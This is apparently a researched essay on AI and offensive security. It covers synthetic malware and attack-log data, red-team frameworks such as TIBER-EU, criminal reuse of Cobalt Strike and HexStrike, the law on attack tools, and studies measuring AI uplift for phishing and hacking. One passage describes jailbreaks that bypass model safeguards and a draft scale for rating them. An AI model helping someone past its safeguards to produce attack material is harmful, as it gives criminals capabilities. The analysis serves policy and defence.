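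*Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that generates sequences of opcodes, the names of the basic instructions in a program, rather than complete malware samples. Adding these artificial sequences to the training data improved the classification of rare types of malware by up to 60 per cent on average. Gains of this size are easiest to get where a classifier starts out badly, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on common malware.

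In both studies, researchers tested methods they had designed themselves, and neither study shows how well those methods would work in a commercial product. But the studies do show that a shortage of training examples is a weak reason to ask a model for malware that runs.

### Attack logs written by AI

Companies rarely share real logs because they are full of private information, and attacks make up only a tiny part of those logs. A language model can write as many logs as a team wants, but they may be less useful than they look.

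In *Lev-3B*, Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Cisco trained a small model to identify which of 130 attack techniques a log recorded. They had only 544 real examples to train it on. For the techniques with the fewest examples, they gave GPT-5.5 one or two real records and asked it to write new ones with different details. After a second pass to remove implausible entries and near-duplicates, they had 771 synthetic examples.

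A version of the small model was trained on the real and synthetic examples, along with data for another task. It named the right technique only 34.3 per cent of the time on types of log it had not seen. GPT-5.5 had written the synthetic examples in the format of the records it was shown, so the small model probably learned little from them about logs in other formats.

When the researchers varied the data by adding 28,740 examples of other log-reading tasks, some also AI-written, accuracy on the unseen types rose to 42.1 per cent. But in a separate test of spotting abnormal activity on an unfamiliar system, the finished model made 2,105 confident misses and only 84 confident false alarms. A security team that saw only the false alarms could easily think the model was working well.

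Synthetic logs can also contain artefacts, which are clues left by the way the data was made that would not appear in a real attack. The most basic is a leaked answer. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) reports that its dataset included the correct labels when a model analysed it, which invalidated the results and meant the test had to be repeated.

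Other artefacts are harder to notice. *Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) compared wireless network traffic generated by four language models with real recordings. The overall structure was close, but the models had trouble reproducing the random variation of radio signals. A detector trained on such data could learn to recognise traffic that is too regular, which would not help it detect a real intruder.

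Synthetic data can also leave out the consequences of an attack. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025) describes how the truck maker Scania generated attacks on a vehicle's internal network. An attack that suppresses messages is easy to imitate by deleting them from a recording. But the rest of the recording still comes from a truck working normally, so it does not show how the truck would have reacted to the attack.

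One remedy is to limit what the language model generates. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting employees who misuse their access, uses a program with fixed rules to generate the events and the correct answers, and uses language models only to write the text around them. This prevents contradictions between records, such as an employee logging in at the office while another log has them on a plane. It cannot make the simulated company behave like a real one, so a detector trained on synthetic logs still needs a final test on real logs not used in its training.

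### Asking a model for the rule instead

A model can also help by writing detection rules while the security team supplies the attack data. The model doesn't have to produce an attack this way, but it does have to read about attacks, and safeguards sometimes block that.

*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) presents AutoSigma, a system that turns written reports about attackers into Sigma rules. The paper evaluates whether the rules are valid, can be converted into searches that security software can run, and capture the behaviour in the report. These checks are sensible, but a rule can pass them all and still flood analysts with false alarms when run on a company's actual logs.

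Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft tested AI agents' detection rules on logs recorded from staged attacks, not from a working company. They carried out attacks from 37 public reports on isolated systems and recorded the results alongside ordinary activity. The agents worked in an environment separate from those systems, where they could read the reports, search the logs and revise their rules. The quality of the final rule made up 65 per cent of the score, and the rest was for steps along the way, such as finding the right report.

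The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. The average was 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, where the agents had to connect events from several logs. There were eight cloud tasks, all difficult, so the gap may have more to do with complexity than with the cloud. When the researchers removed the threat reports, the five best models' scores fell by between 0.08 and 0.15. A defender who wants a good rule should therefore give the model a detailed description of the attack.

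Those scores date from March 2026, and newer systems probably do better. Sakana AI used the same benchmark in July to promote Fugu-Cyber, which coordinates several agents. Models already seem useful for writing rules, if someone tests the rules before relying on them.

### The 2006 dispute over new viruses

None of these substitutes fully tests whether security software will stop malware that nobody has seen before, which is what buyers most want to know. In 2006 the US magazine *Consumer Reports* tried to find out by having new viruses made.

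Consumer Reports tested 12 antivirus products on 5,500 new variants derived from six categories of known viruses, according to a Techworld report (Dunn, 2006). The consultancy Independent Security Evaluators helped to create the variants. Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, told Datamation that inexperienced virus writers usually modify an existing virus, so variants were a realistic test. Testing only with known viruses would mainly have shown whether each company kept its signature list up to date.

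The antivirus industry was furious. Virus Bulletin's consultant John Hawes asked in its article *Test company creates malware* (2006) why anyone responsible would add to the glut of new viruses. According to Sunbelt Blog's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review*, Igor Muttik of the antivirus company McAfee warned that the test viruses could leak and cause real trouble, and objected that the testers could not know which viruses people were likely to meet. Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing* quotes the virus expert Joe Wells as saying that most antivirus companies had rules against knowingly creating viruses and that competent testers did not create them either.

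Others thought the industry was protecting itself. Peter Firstbrook, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Datamation that the companies were "being ridiculous", because catching known viruses was no great achievement. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote in a SANS newsletter (2006) that the companies should thank the magazine for doing product research for them.

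Harley (2006) replied to Paller in *AV Testing SANS virus creation* that variants often fail to work, and that the magazine had published too little about its method for anyone to know whether it had checked that its variants worked. If many of the 5,500 files were broken, the product that detected the most might have been the one most prone to false alarms.

Harley preferred retrospective testing, in which the tester stops updating a product for a while and then tries it on real malware that has appeared since. Seltzer had run such tests and reported in *Ethics and Virus Testing* (2006) that a longer freeze provides more new malware to test with, but the results then describe an older product. He thought the danger of test malware leaking was exaggerated, as there was no notorious case of it. He also noted that the industry respected people who developed exploits, although he believed exploits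 had done far more damage.

Harley's point about verification was the strongest criticism of this particular test, but it supports checking the samples and publishing the method and doesn't rule out creating viruses in general. The argument about leaks applies whenever viruses are created, and the absence of known accidents is only modest reassurance because few laboratories were creating them.

Two weeks after the first dispute, Virus Bulletin (2006) reported that the magazine was being criticised for the opposite mistake. It had tested anti-spyware products with Spycar and apparently no real spyware. Spycar imitates behaviour, so a scan of files on a disk was unlikely to detect it.

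AMTSO later set out the issue as a debate, with arguments and rebuttals, in *Issues Involved in the "Creation" of Samples for Testing* (2016), which it first adopted in October 2009. The paper begins with what counts as creation. Everyone agreed that writing a new program did, but some thought changing a single bit of an existing sample was enough, while others thought the change had to give the malware a new ability.

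AMTSO took no position on whether testers should create malware samples in a laboratory, but it ruled out releasing such samples to the public under any circumstances. In its paper, critics of creating samples argued that testers already had plenty of real material, with more than 45,000 new samples a day in 2009. Supporters replied that retrospective tests no longer worked well for products that depend on constantly updated online services, because nobody can freeze the part that runs on the company's servers. AMTSO took a firmer position against padding a collection, because turning 1,000 samples into 10,000 by repackaging them adds almost no information.

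### Whether AI changes the argument

If AI lets criminals produce variants almost for free, defenders will also have more real variants to collect, which strengthens Hawes's objection that the world already has enough new viruses. Joyce and colleagues were able to include 25,250 malicious files for every week of their study, even after discarding near-duplicates from the same week.

The magazine's question of how well antivirus products handle new malware also matters more when variants are easy to produce, because more victims will be among the first to meet a particular file. EMBER2024's challenge set suggests a way to answer it without writing malware or freezing the products. Researchers can save what each product reported on the day a file first appeared, then check months later which files turned out to be malicious. This method misses malware that the products never learn to recognise,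 but it still provides better evidence than tests using variants whose resemblance to real attacks nobody can check.

An AI model can write 5,500 programs much faster than a laboratory could in 2006, but someone still has to check that each one works and does what the tester thinks it does. Testers will be more tempted to skip this step when they have so many more files to check.

The best remaining reason to create new malware is to test defences against techniques that criminals have not yet used. AMTSO gives the example of a product whose maker claims that it stops all keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. Waiting for criminals to invent a new method would leave customers exposed, while a working demonstration would let the company fix the weakness early. A harmless program that imitates the new behaviour may be enough for this. Both sides in AMTSO's debate agreed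 that testers should never publish new malware they create, since malware authors could learn from it.

In 2006 *Consumer Reports* commissioned a single set of viruses, and an identifiable group of people was responsible for keeping them in the laboratory. A public AI model that wrote working malware for testing would give it to anyone with a plausible story, and the model's developer could not inspect the user's laboratory or even know whether there was one. A person can therefore think that *Consumer Reports* was right to commission the viruses and still support AI companies' bans on malware development.

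## Red-team tools, their criminal reuse and the law

Red teams often need tools that work, because they can't learn from a recording or a disarmed sample how far an attacker would get before anyone noticed. Their use of these tools is legitimate because the work is authorized and supervised.

### How an authorised exercise runs

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets unusually detailed rules for red-team exercises in which hired testers imitate real attackers on the live systems of a bank or other financial firm.

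Only a few people at the bank, called the control team, know about the test. They first set its scope by listing the functions the bank cannot do without, such as settling payments, and the systems behind them. For each system they set at least one goal, or "flag", such as showing that an intruder could change a payment record. The bank's board approves the scope, and the financial authority overseeing the test checks it.

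A contract gives the testers permission to attack the bank and limits what they may do. They may not enter systems outside the scope, deliberately interrupt the bank's critical services, or threaten, bribe or blackmail its staff.

Next, a separate company gathers threat intelligence, usually for four to six weeks. It works out which groups might attack this bank and how, and looks for things a stranger could find and use, such as leaked staff passwords or software with known flaws. The control team then picks at least three attack scenarios. One must threaten the availability of a service, one the accuracy of data and one its confidentiality. The team may also include a scenario that is not based on this intelligence, such as one built on methods no known group has used yet.

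The red team turns the scenarios into a plan that lists the allowed and forbidden techniques and sets ethical limits on deceiving staff. The attack begins once the control team and the authority's test manager approve the plan. It lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly progress meetings. The red team logs everything it does, and the control team can stop the test at any time if it might damage a system.

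Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network. The ECB reasons that real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits, so help makes a short test more realistic. The control team should not hand over the flag or switch off the bank's security controls.

A red team does not need a working attack for every step, even in a test on live systems. If the testers cannot get through the bank's outer defences in the time available, the bank has learned something about those defences and can give the testers a leg-up by letting them in to try the inner ones.

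When the attack phase ends, the control team tells the bank's defenders about the test. The testers have four weeks to report what they did, and the defenders then report what they noticed at each step. Both sides go through the attack together in a "replay". Then, in "purple teaming", they explore what else the testers could have tried and how the defenders might have caught it. The testers also remove any backdoors and other malware they installed, ideally after these sessions.

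The bank gets a list of weaknesses and a plan for fixing them, rather than a pass or fail grade. The process can easily take more than a year.

### Realism required by law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that, for the large banks the ECB supervises, DORA and its technical standards are binding, while TIBER-EU is detailed guidance on how to comply.

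The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains those standards, explains why less realistic tests are not enough. A conventional penetration test often examines one system in isolation. A real attack on a bank might begin with a phone call to the help desk, continue through a supplier's account and end in the payment system, so no single department sees all of it. The regulation also requires secrecy, because staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual.

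The same regulation limits these tests to firms for which they are justified, because the tests are complex and could crash a live system or expose data. Most organisations can learn a lot from a much smaller test.

### Small tests, automated emulation and full frameworks

A retailer that wants to check whether its security software raises an alert when someone creates a new administrator account could run a test from Atomic Red Team, the library that Microsoft's researchers used for some of their attack logs. Each test covers a single technique from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, and many include commands to undo their changes. If no alert appears, the retailer can fix the detection rule and run the test again.

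MITRE's Caldera, which is also free, automates a series of such actions. The tester installs a small program on the machines in the test and chooses a profile of the attacker to imitate. A central server then sends the program instructions, and can use the results of one action in the next. This gives defenders a realistic sequence of events to find in their logs. But because the tester installs the program, the exercise is a poor test of whether a criminal could have got it there.

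A full commercial framework such as Cobalt Strike lets a human tester control the machines they have broken into, move from one to another, and change their approach when something fails.

| | Atomic Red Team | Caldera | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reproduces | One technique | A planned series of techniques | An intruder working through a network |
| Where the realism lies | The traces of a single action | The order of events and the links between them | A person who adapts to the defences |
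| What is missing | What comes before and after | The break-in and most human judgement | Very little |
| A question it can answer | Does this alert work? | Which of this group's usual steps would we see? | Could someone reach the payroll system before we stopped them? |

More realistic tools are also more useful to criminals. A script that creates an administrator account is of little use to someone who has not yet broken in, and anyone who has can probably create the account without it. A full framework saves an attacker months of engineering. Defenders can answer many of their weekly questions with the two simpler kinds of tool, so a request for "red-team help" may not require anything like Cobalt Strike.

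### How criminals came to use Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Red teams use it after an initial break-in to see how much further an attacker could go.

Criminals wanted it for the same reason. They stole older versions and removed the licence protection, which is known as cracking. The UK's National Crime Agency dates this to the mid-2010s and describes the illegal copies as the "go-to" tool for breaking into networks. Legal versions came with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use the software.

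The victims included hospitals. According to Microsoft, attackers with a cracked copy took over more than 80 per cent of the Irish health service's computer system in 2021, forcing an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware that relied on cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The company also saw groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies.

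On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, to disrupt the servers that criminals were using to run the cracked copies. The three could then notify internet providers and national emergency response teams, which helped take the servers offline. This cut the attackers' connection to infected computers, though Microsoft expected the criminals to try again. The case included copyright claims because the criminals had copied and altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code. Microsoft was used to attacking the infrastructure of a particular malware family, but this time it was helping another company regain control of a legitimate product.

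The police followed with Operation Morpheus. In one week in June 2024, the National Crime Agency and its foreign partners targeted 690 illicit instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week they had taken down 593, or 86 per cent.

In early 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 web domains, and the average time between finding a malicious server and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra has an interest in the result, and its announcement doesn't include the starting number or the counting method.

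Two later surveys give a more mixed picture. Both count command-and-control servers, the computers an operator uses to send instructions to the machines they control. In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the servers linked to offensive security tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) puts its share at 38.4 per cent, down from 42 per cent, while the share of a rival tool, Sliver, rose from about 15 to 23.2 per cent.

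These shares do not contradict Fortra's figure, because a tool can keep a large share of a shrinking total and most of the surveyed tools have lawful as well as criminal users. Recorded Future also began tracking more tools in 2025, which would have reduced Cobalt Strike's share even if nobody had stopped using it. Still, Bridewell saw ransomware groups such as Nitrogen and HellCat using Sliver. The crackdown probably made cracked copies scarcer and less reliable, and some attackers probably moved to other tools. None of these figures measures how many attacks the crackdown prevented.

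### What customer vetting could and could not do

Microsoft notes that Fortra vets Cobalt Strike buyers and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls. This makes it harder for a criminal to order a copy under their own name. It also means Fortra knows who its lawful customers are, which must have helped when it had to persuade courts and internet providers that other copies were illegal.

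Vetting cannot control copies that have already leaked. Fortra changed newer versions of Cobalt Strike to block known cracking methods, but the older ones still worked, and Recorded Future says the tool remains so common partly because its leaked source code has long been available. Brute Ratel C4, another closed commercial framework, also leaked and spread through criminal forums.

A hosted AI model is easier to protect in one respect, because a customer who loses access has no old copy to keep using. But they can keep any working attack tool the model has already written for them, and pass it on. Vetting customers therefore gives AI companies far more control over who can request such a tool than over where it ends up.

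### Should anyone publish these tools?

Most red-team tools are free, so their developers have no customers to vet. Recorded Future found that most of the twenty tools with the most servers in 2025 were wholly or partly open-source, so anyone can read and reuse the code. Metasploit, a free framework with a paid version for professionals, ranked second.

Critics can point out that criminals readily adopt such tools, including AdaptixC2, a newer open framework. Bridewell only began tracking AdaptixC2 in 2025, and in each of the last three months of that year it counted more AdaptixC2 servers than servers for either Havoc or Brute Ratel, two better-established tools. Bridewell also saw the ransomware groups Fog, Akira and BlackBasta using it. The many free alternatives also weaken any crackdown on a single product, since attackers who found cracked copies of Cobalt Strike harder to keep running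 could switch to Sliver, another free tool.

Supporters can reply that secrecy has a poor record. Cobalt Strike, the tool with the most servers in both surveys, was a commercial product sold to vetted customers. Publication also lets defenders study a tool before they meet it in an attack. Recorded Future notes that open code can make remote access trojans, malicious programs that give an intruder control of a computer, easier for security software to detect. Open code has also led to many altered versions, though, and some of these will presumably evade rules written for the original. Free tools also matter to schools and small hospitals that could never afford a TIBER-style test.

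The server counts cannot settle this because they do not show what attackers would have used if nobody had published the tool. A capable state group would probably have built or bought something else. A novice might have given up, and the National Crime Agency's remarks about low skill suggest there are plenty of novices. Publishing small tests of known techniques is easy to justify, since they help defenders a great deal and add little to what an attacker can already do. Publishing a complete new framework is much harder to justify, especially if it hides its activity well and its author releases nothing to help defenders detect it.

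### AI-driven tools

The dispute now extends to tools that use AI to make some of the tester's decisions. HexStrike AI, an open-source platform that appeared in 2025, is meant for authorised red teams, bug bounty hunters and players in hacking competitions. Its AI agents work with more than 150 existing security tools (The Hacker News, 2025). A user can give a general instruction and let the software choose the steps, which helps overworked testers but also people who would not have known the steps.

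According to the security company Check Point, criminals began discussing the tool in underground channels within hours of its release (Press Portal, *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits*, 2025). They wanted to use it against flaws in Citrix network products that had become public the week before.

Some of the coverage went further than this evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* treats the abuse as established, while the account on Press Portal says only that the repurposing "has been claimed". Posts on a criminal forum are good evidence that people want to use a tool, but weak evidence that they have succeeded, because criminals boast and advertise. Forum posts can also understate use by capable attackers. Check Point Research (2026) later warned that most of the AI activity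 visible on forums comes from fairly unsophisticated people, and that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces there.

HexStrike's developer, Muhammad Osama, defended the release in comments to Cybernews, reported by El Cronista. He said he meant to help defenders and red teams, and argued that attackers tend to be opportunistic and chaotic, while defenders can use the same automation to build systematic protection. That is plausible for an organisation that can fix its flaws as quickly as the tool finds them. An organisation that takes a month to install an update gains less, because attackers with the same tool need only one unfixed flaw.

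Anyone could download HexStrike from the start, so the methods that worked against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike are a poor fit. There is no licence to check, and a copyright claim is of little use against people who copy software that its author gave away. If a tool of this kind relies on a hosted AI model, the model's developer may be the only company that can still refuse to serve criminals.

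### How criminal law draws the line

Legislators have made the offence depend on what people intend to do with attack tools. An outright ban on the tools would also ban the tests that DORA requires.

The main international agreement is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, usually called the Budapest Convention. Under Article 6, countries agree to make it a crime to produce, sell, obtain for use or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to a computer. A person commits this crime only if they act intentionally and without right, and intend someone to use the program for such an offence. The article creates no liability where the purpose is not criminal, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Countries may opt out of much of the article.

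The UK's version is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006. It applies to any "article", including a program or data in electronic form, and a person can commit the offence in three main ways:

- They make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article, intending someone to use it to commit or assist a computer misuse offence.
- They supply or offer to supply it, believing that someone is likely to use it in that way.
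- They obtain it, intending to use it for such an offence or to have it supplied for one.

The offence in section 3A, unlike the one in Article 6, does not depend on what the program was primarily designed to do. A criminal who obtains Cobalt Strike to break into a company's network commits an offence by obtaining it, but a consultant who buys it to test that network for the company does not.

The word "likely" has worried toolmakers most, because almost any popular security tool will have some criminal users. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, addresses this in its published guidance on the Act. The guidance recognises that a legitimate security industry makes and uses such articles, and tells prosecutors to consider:

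- whether the author developed the article solely and deliberately to commit an offence;
- whether it is on sale through legitimate channels;
- whether many people use it for legitimate purposes;
- how its use in the alleged offence compares with its original purpose.

Prosecutors should judge whether criminal use was likely by looking at what the tool can do and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. The guidance contrasts sending a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly.

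Fortra does well on all of these points, and someone selling cracked copies of its product on a criminal forum does badly. The developer of a free tool falls in between, because they may have thousands of legitimate users but cannot claim to have chosen them. The guidance does not forbid open publication, but it gives a cautious developer a reason to record what the tool is for and who should use it.

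The campaign to reform the Act has mostly concerned a different offence, unauthorised access to a computer under section 1. Computer Weekly reports that many British security professionals fear this offence could make them criminals, because their work sometimes involves entering a system without explicit permission. For instance, a researcher who traces a gang's activity to a server it has hijacked cannot realistically ask the gang for permission to enter. In December 2025 the government said it was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards.

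Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis said in a written answer that the government was still reviewing the Act (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The next day the opposition proposed that, within a year of a new security bill becoming law, ministers should have to review the need for a defence to section 1 (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The government then included reform in its plans for a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign told The Record that this was "a genuine turning point". But in May 2026 Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that researchers had hoped for a broad legal safe harbour and that the proposal was "much narrower".

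A defence to section 1 might indirectly help toolmakers, because supplying a program for lawful access is not supplying it for an offence. But someone who publishes a tool for strangers would still have to consider how those strangers are likely to use it.

### Why a model cannot easily apply the same test

Investigators usually judge intent after the event. They can seize a suspect's messages, follow payments, interview the supposed client and see what happened to the victim. An AI model that receives a request for an attack tool has to respond before most of this evidence exists.

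A proper red team has a contract authorising its work, but a model cannot tell a genuine contract from a forged one by reading it, and honest testers may not be free to show theirs. The ECB requires everyone involved in a TIBER test to use a code name for the bank, and the European Commission wants names that outsiders cannot connect with the test. Phoning the bank might not help either, because security staff who had not been told about the test would truthfully say they knew of none.

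A genuine contract also covers only certain systems and methods for a limited period. A model that correctly accepted the contract could later be helping with an unauthorised attack, because the control team has halted the test or the tester has strayed onto a supplier's network outside the scope.

The prosecutors' factors also don't transfer well to programs written by a model. They work best for a product such as Cobalt Strike, which has a seller, a price and years of legitimate use. A newly generated program has no sales record or established users, so the remaining factors are its function and the care taken over who receives it. The AI developer can often judge the function from the request, but can show that care only by checking its users in advance.

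## How much attackers gain from AI help

The more an attacker could gain from a model's help, the more carefully the developer needs to check its users. A dull answer that saves a criminal thousands of hours of work may help them more than an alarming one they could have found elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of uplift

Uplift is the difference between two chances of success, weighted by the harm. For a single attempt:

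uplift = (chance with the model − chance with the best alternative) × harm if the attempt succeeds

The best alternative might be a search engine, a free tool, another AI model or a hired accomplice. A model may also let a criminal make more attempts in the same time, so over a week the formula becomes:

uplift = (attempts × chance with the model − attempts × chance with the best alternative) × harm per success

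The table below applies this to an imaginary criminal who works 40 hours a week, using invented figures. Where two figures appear, the first is for a criminal with only the best alternative to the model, and the second is for one with the model's help.

| | Personalised phishing email | Malware variant | Complete attack tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: chance that an attempt succeeds | 2%, then 2% | 5%, then 6% | 0.2%, then 5% |
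| Speed: work per attempt | 30 minutes, then 1.2 minutes | 2 hours, then 80 minutes | 40 hours, then 40 hours |
| Cost: money per attempt | 1 cent, then 5 cents | $10, then $2 | $2,000, then $200 |
| Scale: attempts per week | 80, then 2,000 | 20, then 30 | 1, then 1 |
| Harm per success | $500 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Uplift per week | $19,200 | $16,000 | $48,000 |

The phishing emails are no more convincing than before, and all the uplift comes from sending 1,920 more of them. A study that only compared how persuasive the emails were would find no uplift. With the malware, $4,000 of the uplift comes from better results on the original 20 attempts and $12,000 from ten extra attempts. The attack tool saves no time, but a novice who almost never succeeded now sometimes succeeds.

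The formula leaves out money, but money affects which attacks are worth making. A novice may not attack at all if the tool costs $2,000, and defrauding someone who has only $50 to lose becomes worthwhile once an email takes a minute to prepare.

### Why the baseline moves

Attackers' best alternative to a model keeps improving, so the same help from a model can be very useful one year and useless a few years later. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The company imagines someone using a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, to make the model find the flaw. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker would gain nothing.

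One of the four scores in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks is "capability gain", which measures from 0 to 4 how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. A 4 means that the output is as good as a specialist's, or speeds specialists up significantly, and that misuse would have severe consequences. Output that mixes good answers with many bad ones scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational.

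This is a rating, not a difference in probability, so it can't be used directly in the formula above. It also gives most weight to help that experts would find useful, which makes sense for the most destructive attacks but could understate the danger of a model that lets ten thousand beginners do what a few hundred experts can already do.

AI models are quickly becoming able to complete longer security tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes human experts. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

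Comparing a model only with its rivals can hide how much attackers have gained overall. If five companies released equally capable models on the same day, each model would provide no uplift over the other four, but criminals would be much better off than the day before. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 carry some of this risk. They block searches for software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, so they cover less as those models improve. A developer that also compared its model with what criminals had a year earlier would notice the total change.

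### Whether AI writes better phishing emails

In 2023, phishing emails designed with human expertise still drew far more clicks than emails written by GPT. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reported click rates of 30 to 44 per cent for the GPT emails and 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people designed using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible and relevant.

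A year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly split them into four groups:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
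| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% |

For the AI emails, an automated tool searched the web for information about each person's work and interests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write a message. The information was accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases.

With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on a rate of 54 per cent is roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the experiment cannot show that AI and experts were equally good. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email about a research project for their whole group, while the AI tailored every message. The gap between 12 and 54 per cent therefore reflects the relevance of the emails at least as much as the use of AI.

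A larger test supports the finding that AI can match human writers. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested fraudulent messages that seemed to come from inside the organisation on roughly 9,000 university employees. The AI-written messages were as effective as those written by people, and sometimes more so. In a smaller study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated personalised AI-written emails as slightly more realistic than another group rated ordinary phishing samples (4.17 against 3.77). The more personalised an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious the first group found it.

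The gain in speed is clearer than any gain in quality. When Heiding's team did the same work by hand for four targets, they spent about 34 minutes on each, with 23 minutes going to research and the rest to writing. With a person checking the AI's work, each target took under three minutes. Full automation took no human time and cost about four cents an email. The team calculates that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. That figure depends on assumptions the experiment did not test, such as an income of $136 from each successful fraud.

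Heiding then worked with the news agency Reuters on a test with older people, which Carrier Management (2025) published in full. Reporters used chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three of the nine. About 11 per cent clicked, and five of the nine drew at least one click.

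This shows that chatbots could produce messages that fool older people, but it does not measure how much attackers gain from AI help, because no participant received an email written by a person. It also does not show how many participants would have lost money, since a click led straight to a page explaining the study. Reuters reports that employees fall for 5.8 per cent of the simulations sent by Proofpoint's clients, but those are different people receiving different emails at work.

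The same models can help catch these emails. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to estimate how many such a filter would block at a company that receives thousands a day. The researchers think AI increases attackers' incentives far more than it helps defenders.

### Trials of hacking with AI help

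Breaking into a network takes many steps, and a model that helps with one may not help with the next. AISI therefore commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial of whole attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people were given security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

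AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed any of the three attacks. On the easiest one, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The researchers treat these figures as limited evidence because most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

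Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial had little chance of detecting a difference on them. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. A model that does this may increase the number of people who try to become attackers, even if most fail.

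These results were already out of date when RAND published them in May 2026. The following month, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and act on the results, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The human participants had been given eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20 to run. The instructions required no real knowledge of security, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

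The re-test had no human participants, so it isn't a second uplift trial, but it suggests that the main question has changed. A novice with a chatbot had to understand its advice, carry it out and notice when it was wrong, whereas a novice with an agent needs to do very little of this.

It is less clear who gains most when people and agents work together. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Hack The Box, the training company that published the results, found large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. RAND's trial found the opposite pattern, but the competition's organisers did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so experienced teams may have gained more because they chose better tools.

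Current models can do much more than those in RAND's re-test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, built with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, that has strong security controls and no planted weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

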